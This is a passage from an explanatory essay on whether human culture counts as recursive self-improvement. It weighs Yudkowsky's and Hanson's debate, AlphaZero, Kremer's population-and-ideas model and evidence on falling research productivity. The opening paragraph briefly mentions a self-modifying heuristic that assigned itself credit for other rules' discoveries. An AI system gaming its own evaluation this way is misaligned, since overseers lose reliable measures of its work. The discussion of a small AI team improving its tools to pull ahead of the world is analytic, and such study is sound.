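Condition (d) would leave every part of the improver open to change. The purest example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved the change beneficial. Working systems fall short of this. Liu and colleagues describe several that revise their own methods of improvement but keep some outer procedure fixed. They also cite research suggesting that when a system's internal judges change, it needs an independent standard to check them against. The heuristic that assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries illustrates the need for such a standard.

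If (d) allows no exceptions, it may exclude every system that anyone could trust to improve. A more useful version would depend on how much of the improvement comes from the fixed part. Yudkowsky thinks that in humans most of it comes from the brain's own workings, and that "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry". Someone who thinks most of it comes from methods and institutions could accept the same condition and reach the opposite conclusion about culture.

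Condition (e) is about results, so a system could meet it with a protected level in place. Yudkowsky believes that culture met it this way. He writes that, with brains roughly constant, "knowledge feeds off knowledge with k > 1". He was less sure about the pace, and doubted that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all its earlier history.

Recursive self-improvement requires more than maintaining a level of ability. J. S. Hall, who writes about self-improving AI, imagines that people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves. That AI could build another like itself, but it wouldn't follow that either could keep improving without limit. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues take this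 threshold as a model for self-improving AI.

A society that teaches its children everything it knows is like a machine that builds another machine as capable as itself. To meet condition (e), the society's discoveries would also have to cause further discoveries at least as large. Measuring this would require a common unit for the size of discoveries and a way to distinguish discoveries due to better methods from those due to more people working.

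## The objection that culture leaves the improver unchanged

In his 2008 exchange of blog posts with Hanson, Yudkowsky denied that human history was a case of recursive self-improvement. He agreed that knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, and thought it had done so fast enough to keep progress accelerating. But in his view, people had improved almost everything except the brain, which was making the improvements.

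### The brain as a protected level

His argument has three premises:

1. The human brain does most of the work of finding improvements.
2. Writing, science and other cultural inventions have changed the brain's workings only shallowly.
3. Self-improvement is recursive, in the sense that matters, only if it changes whatever does most of the improving.

If all three are true, cultural history so far is not recursive self-improvement.

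Yudkowsky compared culture with biological evolution. Each adaptation makes others possible, so species can become more complex at an increasing rate. But a wolf with sharper teeth doesn't change how natural selection works, so selection is a protected level. He allowed a few exceptions that did change how evolution searches, such as cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, and he thought evolution sped up after each. Sexual reproduction, for example, mixes the genes of two parents and so gives selection new combinations to test.

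He saw writing and science as similar exceptions in human history, because they reached a little way into the protected level. He compared the rest of human progress to a search that moves from island to island, where good islands tend to lie next to better ones but the searcher's ability to jump never improves.

To show how much the brain contributes, he suggested trying to tell chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment. The advice is useful only to a brain that can already form ideas and imagine tests for them. He also pointed out that no training in clear thinking can turn a randomly chosen person into Albert Einstein. He attributed Einstein's advantage to a few minor genetic quirks, whose effect all the self-help books of the twentieth century could not match.

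The argument allows a self-improving system to have parts that cannot change. Yudkowsky accepted that a machine able to redesign itself would start with a fixed set of basic instructions and would always have to obey the laws of physics. He thought neither would disqualify it, because neither would be doing the improving.

### Five levels and an imaginary mouse

Yudkowsky divided the causes of an achievement, such as a bridge, into five levels. He admitted that the boundaries between them were partly arbitrary.

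| Level | What it contains | Over the last ten thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which designed the brain | Roughly constant |
| Cognitive | The brain's own workings, mostly hidden from its owner | Roughly constant |
| Metaknowledge | Ways of making discoveries, such as science and specialisation | Grew, with a few major advances |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories, such as how gravity works | Grew |
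| Object | Particular problems, such as building a bridge | People solved more and more of them |

A change near the top of the table has wider effects because everything below depends on it. A better theory of gravity helps people design bridges, and a better way of testing theories helps improve theories of gravity and of much else. A better brain would help with all of these.

Yudkowsky argued that in an AI that could redesign itself, the bottom level would connect to the top. Someone might ask the AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories, which seems like a particular problem, like the bridge. If the AI used the solution in its own memory, it would approach its next problem with a different mind. He thought nothing like this had happened to people.

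Yudkowsky wrote that Engelbart's computer mouse "isn't recursive enough". It let people work a computer more easily without changing how they think. He imagined a different mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click. Clicking alone would not be recursive, since each click would add the same amount. But a smarter Engelbart might design a mouse worth two points a click, then use those points to design a better one. That process would be recursive because each mouse would improve the mind that designs the next.

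### How deeply culture changes the brain

School is a slow, limited version of the imaginary mouse, since it raises people's scores on intelligence tests and some of those people go on to improve schools. Learning also changes the connections between neurons, which Yudkowsky did not deny. He called a brain constant if its mechanisms for learning stay the same, whatever it learns.

Yudkowsky also allowed for small genetic changes. The economic historian Gregory Clark had suggested that some populations evolved more patient and industrious habits between 1200 and 1800. Even if that were true, Yudkowsky wrote, it would only adjust a few existing traits. It would be nothing like the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which he attributed to complex new features that depend on one another.

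On this definition, most of the evidence about schooling and reading doesn't contradict his premise. Learning to read changes what part of the visual system does, for example, but the brain makes that change using learning mechanisms it already had. Heyes's theory challenges the premise more directly, because she thinks children learn some of the mechanisms of learning, such as imitation, from the people around them. Culture also helped shape the brain through natural selection, though probably much more over the last million years than over the last ten thousand.

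Yudkowsky treated the depth of a change as a matter of degree. He imagined a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, and thought they would affect the protected level only slightly. The economy might then double about every seven years, but it would keep its basic pattern of growth. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimate that a year of school adds 3.4 points on average, so about eighteen months of school adds as many points as one of these drugs. The comparison is rough, because the drugs would presumably improve thinking in general, while schooling seems mostly to improve particular skills. Still, if a five-point drug would affect the protected level at all, it is hard to see why mass schooling has not. It is therefore more accurate to describe the brain over this period as shallowly changed than as unchanged.

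### Whether the brain is the improver

Supporters of the collective brain would reject the premise that individual brains do most of the improving. In modern science, laboratories, journals, funding bodies and the people who check one another's results also help to find improvements. They affect which problems researchers work on, who hears about a discovery and how soon someone notices a mistake. Almost none of them existed in 1600, so if they are part of the improver, it has changed enormously since then, even though individual brains have not.

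Yudkowsky answered that more brains are a poor substitute for a better brain. A large human skull holds about four times as much as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. He suggested that evolution would have given people four chimpanzee-sized brains if thinking worked better when divided among them. Likewise, he thought that a thousand scientists who read every paper in their field between them and discussed the papers could not match a single mind that had read them all and could see the connections directly.

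Yudkowsky also gave an example of how badly groups can think. Forty-three people at Microsoft had a say in the shutdown menu for Windows Vista. They debated it for over a year and produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. He thought one gifted designer would have done better.

These are good reasons to think that the brain's design limits what a community can achieve, but weaker reasons to leave the community out of the improver. No single mind can absorb a whole field, so the practical choice is between scientists who work together and scientists who don't, and those who work together do much better on most problems. The comparison with chimpanzees explains why people have science and chimpanzees don't. It can't explain why people had so much more science in 2000 than in 1600, because human brains were the same at both dates.

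The comparison with Einstein has a similar weakness, because it compares him with other people who grew up with twentieth-century physics. Learning looks much more powerful if we compare people from different centuries. An ordinary physics student can now work out the shape of a planet's orbit from the law of gravity, which nobody in 1600 could do, however gifted.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports the same conclusion. He wrote that only a foolish boss would replace a programmer who has ten years' experience with ten programmers who have one year each. He meant that the abilities of separate minds don't simply add up. But the experienced programmer has the same kind of brain as the beginners, and is worth more because of nine more years of learning, much of it from other people's code.

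### Engelbart and reinvestable improvement

Even if the brain does most of the improving, that doesn't answer Hanson's question of why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Hunter-gatherers, for example, mostly took plants as they found them, but farmers could breed better ones, which created new ways for everything else to grow. Hanson did note that the overall growth rate has very rarely changed.

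Yudkowsky answered that only "reinvestable improvement" should count, the kind that leads to still better tools, and he doubted that the mouse had produced much of it. Some programmers still preferred Emacs, a text editor they could run entirely from the keyboard, and he did not think computer science would be far behind without the mouse.

In this reply, Yudkowsky switched to a different test that culture can pass, because a gain can be reinvested without changing anyone's brain. For example, Fisher's method of testing several treatments at once saves effort in agricultural research and also in research on how to run experiments. To exclude culture, Yudkowsky needed to show that reinvestment is always weak when it doesn't change the brain. He and Hanson debated this using the example of Engelbart's team.

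Hanson introduced the case with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose engineers use a better version of tool A to improve tool B, then B to improve C, and C to improve A again. The company keeps the improved tools to itself until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson thought that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy. Engelbart came closer than anyone else Hanson knew of to trying UberTool's plan. Since Engelbart's team did not pull ahead of everyone else, Hanson asked in *Friendly Teams* (2008) why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to do so.

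Yudkowsky gave two main reasons why the team had not pulled ahead, and illustrated both with invented figures.

- **Hidden mental work.** Suppose Engelbart expected the word processor to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into fighting the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 per cent. Most of the effort goes into thinking of good arguments and sentences, which happens in the brain and which the software can't reach.
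- **Dependence on outsiders.** Suppose the team makes 1 per cent of the technical progress it relies on and gets the rest from other people. If it becomes 50 per cent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5 per cent.

The point about outsiders explains why one team could not pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but it doesn't apply to a whole civilisation, which has no outsiders to rely on. If everyone who contributes to technology became 50 per cent more productive, all technological progress would speed up. Yudkowsky remarked that the mouse did eventually take over the world, through a broad, slow process that blended into ordinary economic growth. That fits Hanson's point about the need for a large community of makers and users. A loop too weak to sustain itself within Engelbart's laboratory could still sustain itself across a whole society.

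The point about hidden work applies at any scale. If tools can help with only a tenth of the work of invention, even tools that made that tenth instantaneous would speed up the whole by only 11 per cent. But the share that tools can help with has grown. Kepler spent years calculating the orbit of Mars by hand, which in his time only a trained brain could do. A computer can now do the same calculations in well under a second. Culture has repeatedly moved such work out of the head, so even a correct estimate of what tools can't do may be wrong a century later.

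### Farming, industry and inventions in thinking

The five levels would be more than a way of sorting inventions if changes near the top really had produced the biggest jumps in progress. Hanson tested this against history in *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, a post from June 2008. He took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by how much they speed up growth:

1. The arrival of a new improving process, such as natural selection, or brains with culture.
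2. Changes to how an existing process works, such as cells and sex in biology, or writing and science in human history.
3. Ordinary innovations that open the way to others.

If the ranking is right, the greatest accelerations should have come with the beginnings of natural selection and of human culture. The next greatest should have come with cells, sex, writing and science.

Hanson saw little support for this in the fossil record. One list of its main events had five entries, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them were changes to how evolution works, and none was the arrival of a new process. He conceded that the record is too poor for a strong test.

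Hanson counted three great accelerations of seemingly similar size, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. Under Yudkowsky's ranking, the first should have been much larger than the others. Farming and industry also did not seem to begin with inventions that improved thinking. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. Hanson argued that farming more plausibly began when people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He thought that scientific ways of thinking had appeared in many times and places without being particularly useful. He guessed that industry instead needed networks of specialists, which could not form until the economy was large and dense enough.

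Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into what he had written, and admitted that he hadn't thought of farming when he listed major innovations. In his view, learning to sow seeds had no direct effect on how people think. But it put many more brains to work, even if poor nutrition made each one slightly less capable, and it led to the cities where people specialised and invented writing. On this account, farming was an ordinary innovation that changed the improving process indirectly, by enlarging it.

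Hanson answered that this concession undermined the theory. If past accelerations did not generally start with changes to the improving process, he asked, why expect a future change of that kind to cause one?

Hanson has the stronger argument about farming. Writing is even less likely to have caused farming than he suggested, because it appeared thousands of years later. Yudkowsky also treats the number of brains as important in his reply, which is hard to reconcile with his view that adding brains achieves so little.

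Yudkowsky and Hanson are closer on industry than they seem. Yudkowsky's five levels, set out later that year, listed specialisation next to science as a kind of metaknowledge. Hanson's networks of specialists would therefore count as a change in how people make discoveries, and the start of industry would fit Yudkowsky's ranking after all. It would also be a case where the improving process changed a great deal without much change in brains.

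The test also relies on only three accelerations, too few to establish a pattern. Hanson measured capability by population and the use of resources, so farming was bound to look important, while an invention that only helped people think would not show up until it had some material effect. That could take centuries, as it may have between printing and industry. But if the delay can be any length, Yudkowsky's supporters can credit almost any acceleration to some earlier invention of this kind, which makes the ranking very hard to refute.

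### Three routes to improvement

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways a system can improve recursively and match each to a process in human history, rather than choosing a single improver.

| Route | What changes | In human history | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | The design of the system | Evolution of the brain | New model designs and chips |
| Memetic, or cultural | A store of reusable results | Textbooks, tools and theories | Proofs, software and training data |
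| Cooperative | How members divide the work | Specialised occupations | Teams of specialised AI agents |

The cooperative route is recursive because the gains from specialisation go into more specialisation, so it involves more than gathering a large group once. If a village's potters make better storage jars, less grain rots, and the village can feed another full-time craftsman. His work may then free up food for someone else.

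Yudkowsky could agree with Genewein and colleagues that the cultural and cooperative routes have recently raised people's abilities more than the genetic route has. In his terms, only the genetic route changes the cognitive level, and the other two work on metaknowledge and the levels below it. He could also agree that the genetic route may matter much more for AI, which can examine and edit its own design quickly and in detail.

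They disagree about which routes count as recursive self-improvement, and the classification can't settle that. Genewein and colleagues use the term so broadly that any data someone can reuse later to save mental effort contributes to the cultural route, which would include a bus timetable. They add to the argument a working example of a system that improved itself a great deal without any change to its design.

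### AlphaZero's fixed design

The example is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It began with the rules and random moves, and learned by playing against itself. It improved in a cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search procedure uses the suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
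3. After many games, a training procedure adjusts the network so that it predicts the moves the search chose and the results of the games.
4. The improved network gives better suggestions, so the next search finds better moves still.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. During training, its search procedure, training procedure and network layout stayed as its programmers had written them. Genewein and colleagues therefore place AlphaZero on the cultural route, with a fixed "genetic" setup. Its design corresponds to the human brain, and what the network has learned corresponds to culture.

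A system can improve itself recursively even if one part of it never changes. AlphaZero has an unchanged part, yet it meets the usual definition, at least within one game, because each gain in the network helps the search produce the next gain. Yudkowsky never claimed that a fixed part was disqualifying by itself. He objected only to a fixed part that does most of the improving.

It is hard to say whether AlphaZero has such a part. The network helps choose the moves it later learns from, so it seems to belong to the improver. If it does, the improver changed enormously through learning alone, and a scientist whose training guides her next discovery should count as a changed improver for the same reason. If the improver is only the search and training procedures, then it took the program from random moves to superhuman play in a few hours without changing, and it is no longer clear why it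 should matter so much whether the improver changes.

Yudkowsky could point out that AlphaZero's progress levelled off, which Genewein and colleagues cite as an example of how repeated self-improvement often runs into diminishing returns. If AlphaZero's fixed design set the limit, a fixed brain might eventually limit culture too. But the limit may have come from the game instead, since a player who already makes very few mistakes has little left to learn. We can't tell which explanation is right from the levelling-off alone.

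AlphaZero is also narrower than culture. DeepMind had to train a separate network from scratch for each game, so mastering chess did not help the program learn Go. It became better at improving its chess without becoming better at learning in general. People can use a method from one subject in another. Mathematicians developed the method of least squares around 1800 to calculate the orbits of comets and planets from imperfect observations, and researchers now use it in almost every science.

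## Whether the growth of knowledge speeds itself up

Testing condition (e), a self-sustaining loop, requires a common unit for improvements. Economists provide one by treating knowledge as a quantity, A, that multiplies what people can produce from the same land and labour. A discovery that raises output by 1 per cent counts equally whether somebody made it in 3000 BC or last year. An advance in A could speed up later advances by making discovery easier, as writing did, or only by feeding more people, as the heavy plough did.

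### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer built the best-known model of the route through people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined Thomas Malthus's idea that population grows until the land can support no more with the idea that more people means more inventors. His argument runs as follows:

1. With a fixed amount of land, p people produce A × p^α. Since α is less than 1, each extra worker adds less than the one before.
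2. Output per person is therefore A ÷ p^(1−α), which falls as the land fills up.
3. When people have more than a certain income, their numbers grow, and when they have less, their numbers shrink. Income per person therefore keeps returning to the same level, so p^(1−α) must rise in proportion to A.
4. It follows that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as knowledge. If 1−α is one third, which Kremer thought a generous estimate, a 1 per cent gain in knowledge supports about 3 per cent more people.
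5. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person.
6. Putting steps 4 and 5 together, population grows at the rate g × p/(1−α).

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast. Population size has a much weaker effect in Henrich's model, where each tenfold increase in the number of learners adds only a fixed amount to the skill gained in each generation.

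Suppose that a population of one billion is growing at 1 per cent a year. By Kremer's rule it will grow at 2 per cent when it reaches two billion and at 4 per cent when it reaches four billion. With p in billions, the number of people added each year is 0.01 × p². This means that 1/p falls by exactly 0.01 a year. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero after 100 years, and the population is then infinite:

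p = 1/(1 − 0.01t)

| Year | Population (billions) | Growth rate | Years until it doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 50 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 25 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 12.5 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 6.25 |
| 100 | Infinite | Infinite | None |

Growing at a constant 1 per cent, the population would have reached only 2.7 billion by year 100. Growth like that in the table is called hyperbolic: the percentage rate rises as the population grows, and the formula becomes infinite at a finite date. A real population could follow such a formula for a long time, but not all the way to that date.

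In 1960, the growth of the world's population seemed to be speeding itself up. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 population estimates from the previous two thousand years, which became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times the formula implied: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016, and six months by the end of 2025. A historian interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) said that the formula's forecasts stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. The population was a little over eight billion when the date arrived.

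### A million years of population estimates

Kremer tested the same relationship on estimates going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth that was 0.52 percentage points faster, and differences in population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. The last column of the table shows what growth would have been at exactly 0.52 percentage points per billion people.

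| Date | Population (millions) | Estimated growth per year | Growth at 0.52 points per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The fit is close between 1500 and 1900 and poor before that. In 5000 BC, estimated growth was about thirteen times what the proportion implies. The 92 per cent figure barely reflects this because the early rates are so low that even a thirteenfold error is a small fraction of a percentage point. Kremer's evidence that growth sped up before industrialisation rests more on long averages. By his figures, population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year from then until 1600.

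His other test compares regions that were cut off from each other, so it doesn't need accurate growth rates. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world. People on each side presumably began with similar technology, but the larger regions had more people. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, when Europeans were beginning to put the regions back in contact.

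| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island, near Tasmania | Under 0.01 | None | 0 |

Kremer's ranking of the regions by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering but had tools that Tasmanians lacked. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If area made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance only one time in 24.

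The model predicts the order of the regions better than it predicts their population densities. For it to match the density of Europe, Asia and Africa by 1500, growth would have had to rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the figure from the world data. Even then, the model gives the Americas only about a sixth of their estimated density. The regions also differed in more than size. Eurasia, for example, had more wild plants and animals suitable for farming, which could have put it ahead even without more inventors. Still, this comparison is the better evidence that population size matters, because it doesn't depend on knowing how fast the world's population grew in 5000 BC.

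### Poor data and separate eras

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concluded that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. He also examined estimates from archaeology and found little sign of hyperbolic growth before modern times. He argued that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that this could have been a single change rather than the continuation of an ancient trend.

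Estimates of economic output can't settle the matter because they aren't independent of population estimates. The economist Brad De Long's widely used output series combines Kremer's population figures with estimates of income per person, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

In a reply below the post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of the criticism. He noted that if the estimate for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the apparent speed-up after that date may not be real. But he thought that bad data should leave people uncertain rather than persuade them that growth changed in sudden steps. Since 1500, when the data are better, growth has sped up fairly continuously. A theory of separate steps also has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit the past better even if it is wrong.

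David Roodman, who had modelled long-run growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim by requiring the growth rate to be proportional to size. If the growth rate is proportional to size raised to any power B above zero, the quantity still becomes infinite in finite time, though a smaller B delays this. A quantity that starts at 1 per cent annual growth becomes infinite after 100/B years, which is 100 years if B is 1 and about 182 years if B is 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output since 10,000 BC. But his own model underestimated the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as the world reached by 1820. He accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes.

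Robin Hanson had already proposed a theory of that kind in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), which divided the past two million years into eras of hunting, farming and industry. Output grew at a roughly steady percentage rate within each era, and each era's rate was about a hundred times the previous one's. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson estimated that world output was doubling about every 15 years, some sixty times faster than in the farming era, which implies that output then took about 900 years to double.

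On this view, an economy doesn't grow faster just because it gets bigger. A farming society with twice as many people would keep growing at the same percentage rate until some rare change began a new era. Hanson's theory fits the Industrial Revolution, but it rests on only three eras, and he grants in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the earlier ones are poor. He also thought the industrial economy was still speeding up toward a doubling time of about six years, but world growth has been slower since he wrote.

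The evidence is good enough to say that growth sped up greatly between 1500 and the mid-twentieth century. For the thousands of years before that, the evidence fits both a smooth acceleration and a series of steps.

### When richer people had fewer children

Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, compared the size of the human population with its growth rate, using annual figures from 1800 to 2023. Until the end of the 1940s, the growth rate rose as the population rose. After a short transition the relationship reversed, and since 1962 the growth rate has fallen as the population has risen. The change came later in the poorest regions, where families were largest.

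Von Foerster's formula did not allow for slowing population growth, but a fuller version of Kremer's model does. In the simple version, population instantly catches up with any gain in knowledge. But families can have only so many children, so once knowledge grows fast enough, output grows faster than population and people become richer. Extra money keeps more children alive when incomes are low, but at higher incomes parents tend to have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on educating each child. Population growth therefore slows because the loop has made people richer, not because they run out of food.

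Kremer published this explanation in 1993, when the slowdown was already visible, so he did not predict it. The explanation fits the fact that the slowdown came later in poor regions. It also distinguishes this slowdown from earlier ones, such as those after the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, when growth fell because people died. Roodman points out in an essay for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can be sure this one won't. But if a new burst made people even richer, they would not obviously have more children, so it might not restart Kremer's loop.

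### Knowledge with a fixed number of researchers

Without a growing population, any acceleration has to come from knowledge itself. Economists often describe this part of the process with the equation

growth of A = θ × S × A^(−β)

where S is the number of researchers, θ is how productive they are, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as knowledge grows. Kremer discusses a version by the economist Charles Jones, who is not the Jones who studied the burden of knowledge. If β is 1, each doubling of knowledge halves the percentage gain that a researcher brings about in a year. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

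Suppose the number of researchers stays constant. If β is above zero, A^(−β) falls as knowledge (A) grows, so the growth rate falls too. Each doubling of knowledge then takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

| β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years |
| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years |
| 1 | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
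| 3 | 117 years | 933 years | 7,467 years |

Knowledge speeds up its own percentage growth only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find. Kremer considered whether this alone could explain the past, with no effect from population. His ancient data can't rule it out because, in his model, a world with twice the knowledge supports eight times as many people. Growth in proportion to population therefore looks the same as growth in proportion to the cube of A, and the cube relationship corresponds to a β of −3.

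In the twentieth century, population stopped keeping pace with technology. If β had been −3, the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made technology grow eight times as fast. No such acceleration happened, and Kremer concluded that β can't be below zero. He conceded that β might have been negative until recently and then changed, but thought this unlikely, since modern inventors rely on earlier science more than their predecessors did. The regions that the sea cut off are also evidence against an earlier negative β, because they presumably started with similar knowledge but had populations of different sizes.

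Growth can still speed up when β is positive, provided that more knowledge leads to enough new inventors. Suppose β is 1 and a doubling of knowledge supports eight times as many people. If the same share of them invent things, there are eight times as many inventors, each half as productive, so knowledge grows four times as fast. With a β of 3, each inventor would be an eighth as productive, and the growth rate would stay the same. In Kremer's model, growth could therefore accelerate for thousands of years while discovery became steadily harder for each person.

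Whether knowledge alone meets condition (e) depends partly on how one measures the size of an improvement. Suppose A is 100 and growing at 2 per cent a year, and a lucky discovery raises it to 101.

- If β is 0, A still grows at 2 per cent a year. The discovery's contribution remains 1 per cent of the total, so in percentage terms it has led to no further improvement. In absolute terms it has, because 1 per cent is worth two units once A has doubled.
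- If β is 1, researchers add two units a year with or without the discovery. Its contribution remains one unit, which is a shrinking percentage.
- If β is above 1, its contribution shrinks by either measure, because the discovery makes later ones so much harder that researchers add fewer units than they otherwise would.

In percentage terms, the reproduction factor k for knowledge alone is therefore at most zero. Yudkowsky's claim that knowledge feeds off knowledge with a k above 1 can hold only if k is measured in absolute units and β is low, or if the number of researchers grows along with knowledge.

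### How fast research productivity has fallen

Estimating β requires comparing progress with the effort behind it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for several industries and the American economy as a whole. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers, which it estimates by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

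Their best-known example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a computer chip tends to double about every two years. The pace held steady for decades, but keeping it up took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. According to the 2017 working-paper version, research productivity also fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease, and it fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies studied.

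Falling productivity in each field would not matter much if people kept opening new fields. For example, improvements to steam power might run out just as electricity arrives. Bloom and colleagues therefore checked the whole economy, which includes any new fields. They found that since the 1930s, American research effort had risen 23-fold while technology had grown somewhat more slowly than before, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

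These figures give a rough value of β. If growth is steady, β equals the number of times research effort doubled divided by the number of times technology doubled. Chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so β for chips is about 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year. If technology grew by about 1.6 per cent a year over the period, β is about 3.

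Moore's law is therefore a rather mild case of ideas becoming harder to find. Each doubling of chip density made the next one only about 15 per cent harder. Researchers needed 18 times the effort because there had already been so many doublings. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of technology made further growth about eight times harder. With a fixed number of researchers, that corresponds to the last row of the table, where the second doubling takes more than nine centuries.

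Kremer's own estimate of β was only 0.6. He assumed that the number of inventors grows at the same rate as the population, which he put at 1 per cent a year, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had grown by 4.3 per cent a year. Much of modern progress has come from moving a larger share of people and money into research, and that share can't rise forever. If β had been as high as 3 in the past, a doubling of knowledge would have supported just enough extra people to keep growth steady. Garfinkel similarly found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when a key part of it is estimated from more recent data.

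Research methods have kept improving. A better method, such as Fisher's way of testing several treatments at once, raises θ. But θ isn't directly visible, and the measured fall in research productivity already includes every gain from computers, statistics and better laboratories. Those gains were too small to make up for the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Before the twentieth century, gains may sometimes have outweighed the growing difficulty. Kremer found some signs of a break in his data around 1800 and thought research productivity might have risen then.

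### Challenges to the measure

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises technology by a fixed percentage. They admit that a title about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve might have described their paper more accurately. A critic could say that ideas are as plentiful as ever and that something else has slowed growth.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) use 45 years of records on American companies to argue that ideas aren't getting harder to find. They counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth, and found that companies were getting more patents for a given amount of research. Companies whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady. But the part of companies' growth that patents didn't account for declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't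 Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

Patents are also an imperfect measure, because a small change to a razor and a new kind of medicine can each count as one patent. The count can therefore rise even if knowledge doesn't. But the steady link between patents and growth makes it harder to dismiss the extra patents as worthless. If Fort and colleagues are right, a β of 3 overstates how much harder discovery has become, and part of the slowdown comes from how businesses use their discoveries.

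Even with their findings, the evidence counts against the idea that knowledge speeds up its own growth. Whatever the reason, technology did not grow faster when research effort rose enormously. Anyone who thinks existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge strongly enough to accelerate growth without more researchers has to explain why growth didn't accelerate.

### Whether progress is linear or exponential

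Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether progress accelerates. In the essay that Yudkowsky answered for MIRI, Chollet wrote that civilisation's self-improvement loop had "only resulted in measurably linear progress in our problem-solving abilities". He thought that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920. He also claimed that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice, because they always run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replied that this was "falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale".

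World output has not grown in a straight line. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* uses De Long's figures to list how long each doubling took. The first after AD 1 took about 1,000 years, the one that ended in 1765 took 200, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was slower still. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth rose roughly with the size of the economy but has fallen far behind that trend in the last half-century. Even if the ancient figures are unusable, the modern ones refute Chollet's claim that exponential growth doesn't happen in practice.

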